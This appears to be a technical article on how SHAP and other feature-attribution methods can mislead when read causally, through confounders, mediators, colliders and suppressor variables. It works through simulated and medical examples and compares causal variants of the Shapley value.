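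A common cause also distorts the apparent effect of bugs, but in the other direction. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more likely to report them, so a large number of reports is mainly a sign of a committed customer. Running into a bug lowers the odds of renewal by less than 2%, and reporting it has no effect.

By contrast, the data included usage and recent upgrades, the common causes behind advertising spending. Given these inputs, spending adds only random noise and is unnecessary for prediction, but XGBoost still used it.

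The reason is the penalty on complexity, known as *regularisation*. Suppose the outcome equals usage plus recency of upgrade, and spending happens to equal the same sum. A linear model then makes identical predictions whether it gives usage and recency a weight of 1 each or gives a weight of 1 to spending alone. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for the model with the real causes and 1 for the model with spending, so it selects spending. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, which spreads the weight over all three features but still gives spending twice as much as either cause.

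The same logic applies to XGBoost, although it penalises complexity differently. Each tree in the simulation could split the customers at most twice in succession. Spending was below 1 for customers without a recent upgrade and mostly above 1 for the rest, and within each group it rose with usage. Splits on spending alone could therefore separate customers by both usage and upgrade.

With more data and a lighter penalty, the attribution of spending should shrink, whereas those of discounts and bugs would stay wrong. Dillon and colleagues found no sign that spending had an effect when they analyzed the same data with double machine learning, a method that adjusts for other features. But the spending result is more dangerous in practice, because it sounds reasonable. Most people would question a chart suggesting that bugs increase renewals, but they could easily believe that advertising does,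 and the company might learn otherwise only after paying for the advertising.

The economy's attribution was correct because in the simulation the economy varies independently of everything else that affects renewal. Dillon and colleagues plotted how much the features overlap in what they reveal about renewal, and the economy overlapped little with the rest. This plot can show redundancy among recorded features, but it cannot rule out a hidden common cause. Discount and bugs reported were both badly confounded, even though they were also fairly independent of the other recorded features. In real data, people would have to rely on what they know about regional economies and subscriptions to justify trusting the economy's attribution.

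### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical example comes from the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept their death rate low.

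Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change the asthma weight by hand.

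Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see exactly how each feature changes the prediction. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

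The models in which people found the pattern were transparent, and no one computed a Shapley value. The explanation of the model was already complete and correct, so better explanations would not have removed the problem. Transparency did, however, let doctors notice a claim that contradicted what they knew.

The causal structure differs from the factory's. Intensive care is a step between asthma and death, not a common cause of both. The factory would match this case if it had recorded load but not visits, and the visits had worked so well that heavily loaded machines failed less often than the others. For the hospital's question of whether to admit a patient, asthma is a common cause because it affects both who gets intensive care and who would die without it.

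The same model contains a plainer case of a hidden common cause. It predicted a lower risk for patients who had not had a blood urea nitrogen test, which measures kidney function. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The doctor's impression, which is not in the data, is linked to both the missing test and the patient's survival, so skipping the test would not itself improve a patient's chances.

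### When an attribution tracks an effect

The economy feature shows that a predictive model can sometimes get a causal effect right. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, work out when this happens by comparing the formula for a partial dependence plot with one used in causal research. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. An analyst sets the feature to one value in every record, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. Each point on the plot is the marginal value function with only that feature known. Causal researchers use a formula of the same form, back-door adjustment, to calculate the effect of an intervention from passive observations. The second bookshelf formula was an example, with social position as the variable to adjust for. In general, there can be a set of such variables, C. The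 plot and the back-door formula give the same number if C consists of all the other inputs and the model's output is the true average outcome for every combination of inputs.

The formula is valid only if C is a suitable set. A *back-door path* is a route through the causal graph from the feature to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature, such as visit ← load → failure. C has to block every such path and must not contain any consequence of the feature. Including a common cause blocks the path through it, while including a collider can open a path that was closed. A partial dependence plot therefore has a causal reading for a given feature if four conditions hold:

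- The other inputs block all back-door paths between the feature and the outcome, which usually means that they include the common causes.
- None of the inputs is a consequence of the feature or of the outcome.
- There is enough overlap: for each combination of the other inputs, the data contain cases with different values of the feature.
- The model is close to the true average outcome for each combination of inputs.

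Only overlap and fit can be checked from the data alone. Advertising spending has poor overlap, because any two customers with the same usage and upgrade time differed in spending by at most a tenth. The records contain almost no evidence of what happens when only spending changes, so the complexity penalty could determine how the model used spending.

A good fit cannot make up for violating the other conditions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) includes a simulated linear model that explains 94% of the variation in the outcome. All five features have coefficients of about a third in absolute value, but three of them do not cause the outcome.

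Even when the conditions hold, a Shapley value does not exactly equal the effect. If a model is additive in a feature, meaning that the feature's contribution does not depend on the other features, the feature's SHAP values equal its partial dependence plus a constant. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) proves this for boosted trees. The difference between two cases' SHAP values then equals the difference between their points on the partial dependence plot, and it is an effect whenever the plot is causal. The factory's original classifier, with load among its inputs, is not additive. For heavily loaded machines, the SHAP values for having and lacking a visit differ by 8.75 points, halfway between the average effect of a visit on all machines, 7.5 points, and its effect under heavy load, 10 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the exact relationship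 between interventions and the marginal value function as an open problem.

### Why the conditions rarely hold for every feature

Even with only two features, the original factory classifier meets the conditions for visits but not for load. They hold for visits because load, the only common cause, is an input. The marginal entries for "visit only" are 17.5% with a visit and 25% without, exactly the risks under the two visiting policies.

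The marginal entry for load is wrong because visits are a consequence of load. Moving a machine to heavy work also makes a visit more likely, so the machine's risk becomes 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32%, assuming that nothing else affects both load and failure. The marginal entry is 35% because its calculation leaves the visits as they were. The conditional entry for load is correct at 32%, but the one for a visit is wrong at 25%. Neither value function gives the correct risk for both features.

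Features that come last in the causal order generally have the best chance of meeting the conditions, because none of the other inputs can be their consequence. Zhao and Hastie therefore examine acceleration in data on 398 car models, where it depends on weight, engine and the other recorded features. Acceleration is strongly correlated with fuel economy, but the partial dependence plots suggest that its own effect is small, and three learning algorithms give conflicting directions for it. Country of origin comes before all the other features, so a plot that holds engine size and weight fixed cannot show its total effect. To estimate that effect, Zhao and Hastie use the raw comparison between countries.

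Zhao and Hastie also analyse 39,797 news articles. Editors usually settle a headline's tone near the end of the work. Articles with very positive headlines get up to 30% more shares in the raw data, but in the plots the effect of tone is at most 10%. Even that estimate is valid only if the recorded features include everything that affects both tone and popularity. They treat such results as hypotheses to test in a more carefully designed study.

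Feature selection adds to the problem because developers choose features for their predictive value. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, compare two questions about blood clots in cancer patients. To predict who will get a clot, an earlier study started with twenty candidate features and kept two, the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk, Arnold and colleagues would adjust for age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, which affect both the treatment and the risk. They would leave out the platelet count because chemotherapy acts partly through it. D-dimer is an excellent predictor, but it is a consequence of clotting, so including it would violate the condition on consequences whichever cause of clots is being studied. As in Westreich and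 Greenland's HIV example, estimating the effect of a different cause usually requires a different model.

*Lost without a cause* describes a study of COVID-19 deaths among 17 million people. The study put age, habits and existing illnesses into a single regression, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk of death than people who had never smoked. The researchers warned against interpreting the results causally, but according to *Lost without a cause*, readers did so anyway, and some policies followed that may have put vulnerable people at greater risk.

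In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give conditions under which changing a model's inputs can reveal direct causes. They switch a feature between two values in every record, leave the other inputs alone, and average the change in the model's output. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if the data contain all the relevant variables and no consequences of the outcome, the model reproduces the true probabilities, and no causal influences happen to cancel out. Under these conditions, an expert needs to know only which features come before the outcome, not the whole causal graph. However, the average does not give a direct cause's total effect, and it is zero for a cause that acts only through other inputs.

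Cheng and colleagues also extend the result to data with hidden causes, but there they count a feature as correctly identified if it is a direct effect of a hidden cause. Bugs reported would therefore count as correct in the subscription data, because it reflects the customer's need for the product. That standard may be good enough for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but it doesn't help a company decide what to change. When the hidden causes had no connection to any recorded feature, agreement with the true causes fell further. In simulations with 40 variables and logistic regression, agreement was 83% with two such hidden causes and 70% with six.

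Confounding can also distort how one feature's attribution varies with another. Westreich and Greenland consider a case where the effect of HIV on stroke really is larger among smokers, but an unmeasured factor linked to smoking causes the difference. Even if the attribution for HIV is correct for both smokers and non-smokers, a doctor could not conclude that quitting smoking would make HIV less dangerous for a patient.

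## Intermediate steps, selected samples and features that cancel noise

A hidden common cause is one of three problems in Carriero and colleagues' simulation of kidney disease. They generated patients from a known causal graph and trained XGBoost on 20,000 hospitalized patients. The features were smoking, hypertension (high blood pressure), age and insulin prescription. On 100,000 new patients, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.80, which means that if we randomly pick one patient with kidney disease and one without, it gives the patient with the disease a higher predicted risk 80% of the time. It was also well calibrated. For example, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the disease.

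SHAP ranked insulin first because the data did not record diabetes, which leads to both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease. Recording it would probably have fixed insulin's rank, but it would not have fixed the attributions of smoking and age, which were misleading for other reasons.

### Mediators

In the simulation, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Smoking has no other effect on the kidneys. Smoking had the smallest attributions of the four features.

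An invented example shows why. Half of a town smokes. Hypertension affects 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Kidney disease affects 15% of people with hypertension and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. The risk of kidney disease is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9% for smokers and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7% for non-smokers. If the two groups are otherwise alike, smoking raises the risk by 2 percentage points. But a classifier that has data on hypertension can ignore smoking, because its best output is 15% for people with hypertension and 5% for people without it. If it does, the marginal Shapley value of smoking is zero. The conditional value is +0.5 percentage points for a smoker with hypertension, because smoking is a sign of hypertension when it is added to the calculation first.

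The high attribution of hypertension is reasonable, since hypertension causes kidney disease in the simulation and treating it would prevent some cases. But it would be wrong to conclude from the chart that smoking is harmless.

The subscription data of Dillon and colleagues contain a similar pair of features. Every sales call also counts as an interaction with the customer, and interactions make renewal more likely. XGBoost attributed most of the effect of sales calls to interactions. In the published code, however, only about 40% of the effect runs through interactions. Another 47% arises because calls increase the customer's need for the product, and the remaining 13% is direct. XGBoost probably attributed too much to interactions because the two features were hard to distinguish, as about 82% of customers had no interactions apart from sales calls.

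Dillon and colleagues then trained a classifier on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values agreed better with the true effect. This worked because sales calls vary at random in the simulation. In real data, dropping the other features could also remove a common cause that the classifier needs. When analysts cannot tell whether a feature is a common cause or a mediator, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to keep it. Leaving out a common cause can create a false effect, while including a mediator tends to hide or split a real one. This advice fails for colliders, because including one can also create a false effect.

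### Selected samples

A collider can distort attributions even if it is not among the features. In the kidney simulation, kidney disease is more common in older people, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. But among the hospital patients in the training data, older people had a lower risk, and SHAP showed age as protective.

Suppose that 10% of a town's older people and 5% of its younger people have kidney disease. The hospital admits 60% of people with the disease, whatever their age. For other reasons, it admits 20% of the older people without the disease and 4% of the younger ones. Out of 1,000 older people, the hospital admits 60 with the disease and 180 without it, so 25% of the older patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 younger people, it admits 30 with the disease and 38 without it, so 44% of the younger patients have it.

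A classifier for this hospital should therefore give younger patients the higher risk, and it could be useful in similar hospitals. Carriero and colleagues warn that an attribution with an unexpected sign does not necessarily mean the model works badly. But ageing does not protect the kidneys, and in the town as a whole the classifier would rank the two age groups in the wrong order.

A chart of attributions cannot show this problem. Everyone in the data is in hospital, so hospital admission never varies and a classifier cannot use it. Finding the problem requires knowing how the cases were selected. The same reversal could happen in a factory that keeps records only for machines in its workshop, if the workshop takes in old machines for routine overhauls and newer ones only when something seems wrong.

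### Breakfast and blood glucose

A collider can also be one of the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but ate it anyway. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the others. U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes.

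A classifier can still use C to work out how much of the reading comes from breakfast. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of diabetes:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.34)}}$$

For a reading of 140, the results are as follows.

| Carbohydrate | Average reading without diabetes | Average reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at 140 | Conditional Shapley value of carbohydrate |
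|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 2% | −29.5 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 93% | +16.0 |
| 20 | 93 | 133 | nearly 100% | +19.3 |

After a large breakfast, a healthy patient could easily have a reading of 140. After a small one, that would be very unlikely.

The Shapley value again averages two orders. If carbohydrate comes first, it changes nothing, because breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes. If the reading comes first, the probability of diabetes is 61%, and learning that C = 100 lowers it to 2%. The average of 0 and −59 percentage points is the −29.5 in the table. The marginal version also gives large breakfasts negative values, since raising C in the formula lowers the output whatever the reading is.

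In a chart of these values, a large breakfast would appear to protect against diabetes. Glucose is a collider because both affect it, so holding the reading fixed makes breakfast and diabetes look related. Carbohydrate is a *suppressor*, a feature that improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. Among patients without diabetes, the standard deviation of the readings is about 14, but 10 among those who ate the same amount of carbohydrate.

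Few doctors would believe the chart about breakfast, but a collider can also cause a less obvious error by reversing the sign of a real cause. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, each extra point of body mass index raises the odds of diabetes by about 10%. The other two features are blood glucose and average blood sugar, which both rise with diabetes and with body mass index. A high body mass index got negative Shapley values overall. When the index is added first, it raises the prediction, but that step has only a third of the weight. In the remaining steps, at least one of the blood measurements is already known, and a high index lowers the prediction because it makes a high reading weaker evidence of diabetes.

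Martin and Haufe found a milder case in a model fitted to real measurements of eight proteins. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive relation to the target protein on its own, but its Shapley values were mixed or negative. They propose a Shapley value that uses a causal graph to avoid such errors.

### From linear weights to SHAP

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described the problem for linear classifiers of brain activity. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

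A classifier can even give an uninformative sensor more weight than an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has almost none. The optimal classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one, which raises the correlation between its output and the class to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues suggest replacing the weights with a *pattern*, which consists of the covariance between each sensor and the classifier's output. In this example, the uninformative sensor's entry in the pattern is zero.

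Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, showed that popular attribution methods have the same problem. They derived formulas for a case with two features, where x₁ is the class (1 or −1) plus noise and x₂ is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best classifier uses the sign of

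$$f(x) = \alpha\left(x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right)$$

where α is a positive constant. The term with x₂ is an estimate of the noise in x₁, which the classifier subtracts. The marginal Shapley value of x₂ is exactly this term, including its minus sign. The conditional value of x₂ is more complicated and depends on x₁ as well. Neither is zero in general unless c is zero.

LIME, integrated gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots also give credit to x₂. So do counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse a decision. Considering only the top-ranked features doesn't help, because x₂ can rank above x₁. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is three times as large as the noise in x₂, the weight of x₂ is 2.4 times that of x₁.

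A common test of attributions also misses the problem. It removes the features with high attributions and checks whether the classifier gets worse. Removing a suppressor makes the classifier worse, so an attribution that gives the suppressor a high value passes the test.

The pattern method gives x₂ no credit, and neither do a few other methods that measure how the output varies with one feature across the real data. In the breakfast example, this corresponds to keeping only the step where carbohydrate comes first.

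### The association requirement

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this into a rule. An attribution method should mark a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the outcome:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here e_j is the attribution of feature X_j, and the symbol on the right means that X_j and the outcome Y are not independent. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good classifier uses age to determine whether a patient's pressure is unusual. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age might reject a sound classifier, or start to believe that age itself predicts the disease. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict job performance or to remove its influence from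 another feature.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* calls the rule necessary but not sufficient for three common uses of attributions: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. It is clearly not sufficient for choosing interventions. Insulin is associated with kidney disease, and bug reports are associated with subscription renewals, so both features would still get credit. Age would also keep its misleading sign in the hospital data.

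The rule also conflicts with using attributions to describe the classifier. The diabetes classifier uses carbohydrate, so if a nurse records the wrong breakfast, the predicted probability can change from 93% to 2%. An attribution of zero would hide this sensitivity from anyone checking the system.

Requiring each feature to be associated with the outcome on its own is too strict a test, even for people who want to learn about the world rather than the classifier. Suppose a machine has two valves, each open half the time and independent of the other, and it jams only when exactly one of them is open (the logical function called *exclusive or*). The machine jams half the time when the first valve is open and half the time when it is closed, and the same is true of the second valve. Neither valve alone is associated with jamming, so under this test, neither can be given credit. Yet together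 they determine whether the machine jams, and an engineer could clear any jam by changing either one.

Martin and Haufe also object that measuring importance one feature at a time misses interactions, but their example does not support this. They use the product of two coin flips, each 0 or 1, and state that neither flip is important alone. But each flip is associated with the product, which is 1 in half the cases where the first flip is 1, compared with a quarter of all cases.

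A valve and a breakfast look the same under the rule because neither is associated with the outcome by itself. But only the valve is a cause, since changing it affects the machine, while changing a breakfast does not affect who has diabetes. The rule is therefore a reasonable warning against suppressors, but a feature can fail it and still be a cause.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to distinguish the two kinds of feature by looking only at cases similar to the one being explained. Their example combines an exclusive-or pattern with a suppressor:

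$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class depends on whether the hidden signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and d is noise. None of the three features alone is associated with the class. The best classifier uses all three, because x₃ cancels the noise in the other two. LIME, SHAP and a gradient-based method all assigned substantial importance to x₃.

PatternLocal starts from a local linear model such as LIME's. It then measures how each feature varies with that linear model's output among similar cases in the training data. In the example, it still gave credit to x₁ and x₂ but almost none to x₃. It did better than the other methods on test images with known answers. PatternLocal needs enough training cases close to the one being explained, which may be hard to find when there are many features. It also cannot correct for a hidden common cause or a selected sample,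 because the associations it measures would contain the same errors.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations. The paper describes the size of the problem in real applications as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. It recommends simulating realistic data for the relevant field, with known answers, before relying on a method.

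### Rules about order and timing

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation of this kind for public health in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*. They simulated 100,000 people from birth to their 16th birthday, using statistics from a Danish study of childhood. Each record contained three fixed features, such as the mother's age, and yearly counts of three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES (socioeconomic status) and Dynamic.

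Twelve rules then determined who developed a disease. Three depended on the age at which events happened, three on repeated events, three on the order of events and three on how close together they were. Most of the diseases affected between 1% and 3% of people. In the training data, Coupland and colleagues relabelled 10% of the people with each disease as healthy and an equal number of healthy people as ill. They trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks designed for time series, and tested them on data without these errors.

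SHAP worked well for one of the simpler rules, in which each Loss event adds to a score and earlier events add more. The charts showed Loss as the only influential feature, with larger attributions at younger ages. Another rule requires a Dynamic event before the first Loss event. For this rule, the charts for the whole population showed that both kinds of event mattered, but only the attributions for individual people showed that their order mattered too. For example, someone with a Loss event and no earlier Dynamic event had negative attributions for the years without Dynamic events.

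The attributions were much worse for a rule that added a third condition. A Dynamic event still has to come before the first Loss event, but SES events now offset the effect. The neural network InceptionTime predicted this disease almost perfectly, scoring 99.98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if every person with the disease ranks above every person without it. Logistic regression, which cannot represent the order of events, scored 17%. Yet for a person who met the rule, InceptionTime's SHAP values were negative for every Dynamic event, although the disease could not have occurred without one. Of XGBoost's values for the same events, some were positive and others negative. None of the six models' attributions correctly showed the role of Dynamic events.

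A hidden common cause cannot explain this failure, because the recorded events fully determined the disease. Part of the reason may be that the rule depends on the order of events. A Dynamic event matters only if it comes before the first Loss event, but SHAP gives each event in each year a single number. Errors in estimating the SHAP values could also have contributed. Coupland and colleagues compared the attributions with the rules by examining charts and individual cases, so their results show that an accurate model can have misleading attributions, but not how often this happens.

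They suggest trying SHAPIQ, a method that also credits combinations of features. It might show that a classifier uses two events together. In the breakfast example, however, it would credit the combination of glucose and carbohydrate, even though breakfast has no effect on diabetes.

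## Shapley values that use a causal graph

A causal graph can distinguish the valve from the breakfast, which the association requirement cannot do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that interpreting attributions causally requires a separate, explicit causal model. Several versions of the Shapley value include such a model in their formula. Some of these versions explain the classifier's prediction and others explain the real outcome, and the two kinds can give the same feature opposite signs.

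The factory example shows the differences. Load affects both visits and failures, visits affect failures, and the classifier has both features as inputs.

### Causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige introduced the *asymmetric Shapley value* in 2020. It keeps the conditional value function but averages only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. The user has to supply a causal order, which can be partial.

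In the factory, only the order with load first remains. For the heavily loaded machine with a visit, load gets 32 − 20.5 = +11.5 points and the visit gets 30 − 32 = −2. This order leaves out the step of +4.5 points, in which the visit was a sign of heavy load, so the visit's attribution now has the right sign.

This version also credits causes that act through other features. In the town where smoking harms the kidneys only through hypertension, smoking has a marginal value of zero for a classifier that ignores it. The asymmetric value of smoking is +1 point for a smoker and −1 for a non-smoker. The difference of 2 points is the total effect of smoking.

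### Interventions on the features

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and changes the value function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The unknown features now take the values they would have if somebody set the known ones by hand. The entries for "load only" and "visit only" are therefore 32% and 17.5%, the correct risks under both interventions, which neither the marginal nor the conditional version provided. The Shapley values are

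$$\phi_{\text{load}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(32 - 20.5) + (30 - 17.5)\bigr] = +12.0$$

$$\phi_{\text{visit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(17.5 - 20.5) + (30 - 32)\bigr] = -2.5$$

Janzing and colleagues arrived at the marginal version instead because they intervened on the program's inputs, not on the real features.

We can split each step into a direct and an indirect effect. When load comes first, the output rises by 14.5 points if visits keep their usual distribution, then falls by 3 points when we account for heavily loaded machines getting more visits. When load comes second, the whole 12.5-point step is direct. Averaged over the two orders, load has a direct effect of +13.5 points and an indirect effect of −1.5.

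The user can sort the features into groups and put only the groups in causal order, but must then say whether the features within each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* tests this on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals for those days. Marginal values used temperature to explain both predictions in nearly the same way, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. No experiment could show which division is right. The paper defends its choice by appealing to how people explain events, and it calls for user studies.

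Shapley Flow (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) also explains predictions, but it gives credit to the graph's arrows instead of the features. The arrow from load to the prediction would get one number, and the arrow from load to the visit would get another. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) point out that Shapley Flow assumes no unobserved confounders.

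### From the prediction to the outcome

A correct graph of the features doesn't make a classifier's output causal. In the factory where visits have no effect and the team skips worn-out machines, the classifier and the records of load and visits are the same as before, so the visit still has an asymmetric value of −2 and a causal value of −2.5.

*Do-Shapley values*, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the classifier's output with the real outcome:

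$$v_{\text{do}}(S) = E\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

If visits work as the classifier implies, the do-Shapley values are again +12.0 and −2.5. If visits do nothing, the visit gets zero and load gets +11.5. The analyst needs data on wear, or an experiment, to calculate these values, because wear affects both visits and failures.

Do-Shapley values also require calculating the effect of setting each group of features. Deriving a separate formula for every group is impractical in a large graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a single causal model and uses it to estimate every effect that the graph and data determine.

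In the breakfast example, the do-Shapley values of the glucose reading and the breakfast are both zero, because neither affects who has diabetes. That is correct for someone choosing a treatment, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative.

Causal Shapley values don't solve the doctor's problem either. For a patient with a reading of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, they give carbohydrate about −35 points, further from zero than its conditional value of −29.5. This is a reasonable description of the classifier, because its output falls as carbohydrate rises.

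### Setting the context

Martin and Haufe want an attribution that gives credit to the glucose reading but not to breakfast. They distinguish the feature under study, Xⱼ, from its *context*, the set S of features that come before it in an order. The conditional version compares E[Y | Xⱼ, S] with E[Y | S]. Their *cc-Shapley value*, short for causal context, sets the context by intervention:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr)$$

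The step in which carbohydrate comes first is still zero. When the glucose reading is the context, learning of the large breakfast lowers the probability of diabetes by 59 points in the conditional version. In the new version, somebody sets the reading to 140 regardless of what the patient ate and whether the patient has diabetes. A reading set this way is not evidence of diabetes, and breakfast cannot explain it away. The second step is therefore also zero:

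$$E[Y \mid C, do(G)] - E[Y \mid do(G)] = 15\% - 15\% = 0$$

Nothing in the graph affects breakfast, so setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it, and the glucose reading keeps its conditional value. A reading of 140 gets +62.5 points if carbohydrate intake was 60, but only +16.9 if it was 100. Information about breakfast still matters, but it now changes the reading's attribution.

Each exclusive-or valve, by contrast, gets +25 points if the machine is jammed, because its position raises the probability of a jam from 50% to 100% once somebody has set the other valve.

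A drawback of cc-Shapley values is that they no longer add up to the prediction. After the large breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 2%, about 13 points below average, yet the only nonzero attribution is +16.9. Someone looking at a chart of these values could think the patient's risk is above average.

Martin and Haufe also applied the method to the real protein data, using a known causal graph to predict the level of the protein PKA. The cc-Shapley values for PKC preserved its slightly positive relation with PKA, which the ordinary values had obscured. Many high levels of another protein, P38, had negative ordinary values, and its cc-Shapley values were closer to its simple association with PKA. For Jnk, the two kinds of values were similar. These results fit the explanation that colliders had distorted the ordinary values. But they were compared with simple associations, not with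 experiments that changed the proteins, so they do not show that the new values are correct effects.

The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that the user knows the graph. Even if both are true, the feature under study is only observed, so its own confounding with the outcome can remain. In the factory, the visit's cc-Shapley value is

$$\phi_{cc}(\text{visit}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(25 - 20.5) + (30 - 32)\bigr] = +1.25$$

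This is the same misleading value as in the conditional version, even though the graph is correct and load is in the data. The method removes associations created by colliders, but not those created by common causes. Martin and Haufe could not also intervene on the studied feature, because the glucose reading would then get a value of zero.

The table compares the versions. Its last two columns give attributions, in percentage points, for the heavily loaded machine with a visit and for the patient with a reading of 140 after the large breakfast.

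| Version | What changes | Causal knowledge needed | What it explains | Visit | Carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Only orders with causes before effects | A causal order, which can be partial | Prediction | −2.0 | 0 |
| Causal | Known features are set, and the others respond | A partial order and the reasons for other correlations | Prediction | −2.5 | About −35 |
| Shapley Flow | Arrows get the credit | A graph without hidden confounders | Prediction | One number per arrow | One number per arrow |
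| Do-Shapley | The outcome replaces the prediction | Enough to calculate every effect on the outcome | Outcome, effects only | −2.5 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | The context is set, and the studied feature is observed | A graph without hidden confounders | Outcome, including some associations | +1.25 | 0 |

### When the graph is wrong

*Causal Shapley Values* compares four causal structures that produce identical data on two features but can lead to different attributions. The factory's visit can illustrate this too. Each row below is based on a different assumption about why load and visits are correlated.

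| Assumed relation | Causal value of the visit | Asymmetric value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Load affects visits | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Visits affect load | −0.25 | +4.5 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | −4.0 | +1.25 |
| Load and visits affect each other | +1.25 | +1.25 |

The records of load and visits fit all four assumptions equally well, and the attributions add up to the prediction in every case, so neither check would reveal that an analyst had picked the wrong row. Someone who knows how the maintenance team plans its visits could immediately rule out the three wrong rows.

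A wrong arrow can change asymmetric values even if it connects two independent features. Suppose the valves are independent, but a user adds an arrow from the first to the second. When the machine is jammed, their asymmetric values change from 25 points each to 0 for the first valve and 50 for the second, because only the order with the first valve before the second remains. Their causal values stay at 25 each.

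Bucur (2025), who co-wrote *Causal Shapley Values*, recommends using causal information whenever available, including partial graphs and estimates of effect strengths. This seems sensible for arrows that an expert can defend. For the others, it would be safer to compute the attribution under each plausible graph and report the range.

### Learning the causes from data

*Causal SHAP* (2025), a different method from causal Shapley values, learns a causal graph from the data instead of relying on an expert to supply one. It estimates each feature's total effect on the target and weights the feature's SHAP contribution by the absolute size of that effect. A feature with no causal path to the target gets an attribution of zero. The weights are never negative, so they cannot correct a contribution that has the wrong sign.

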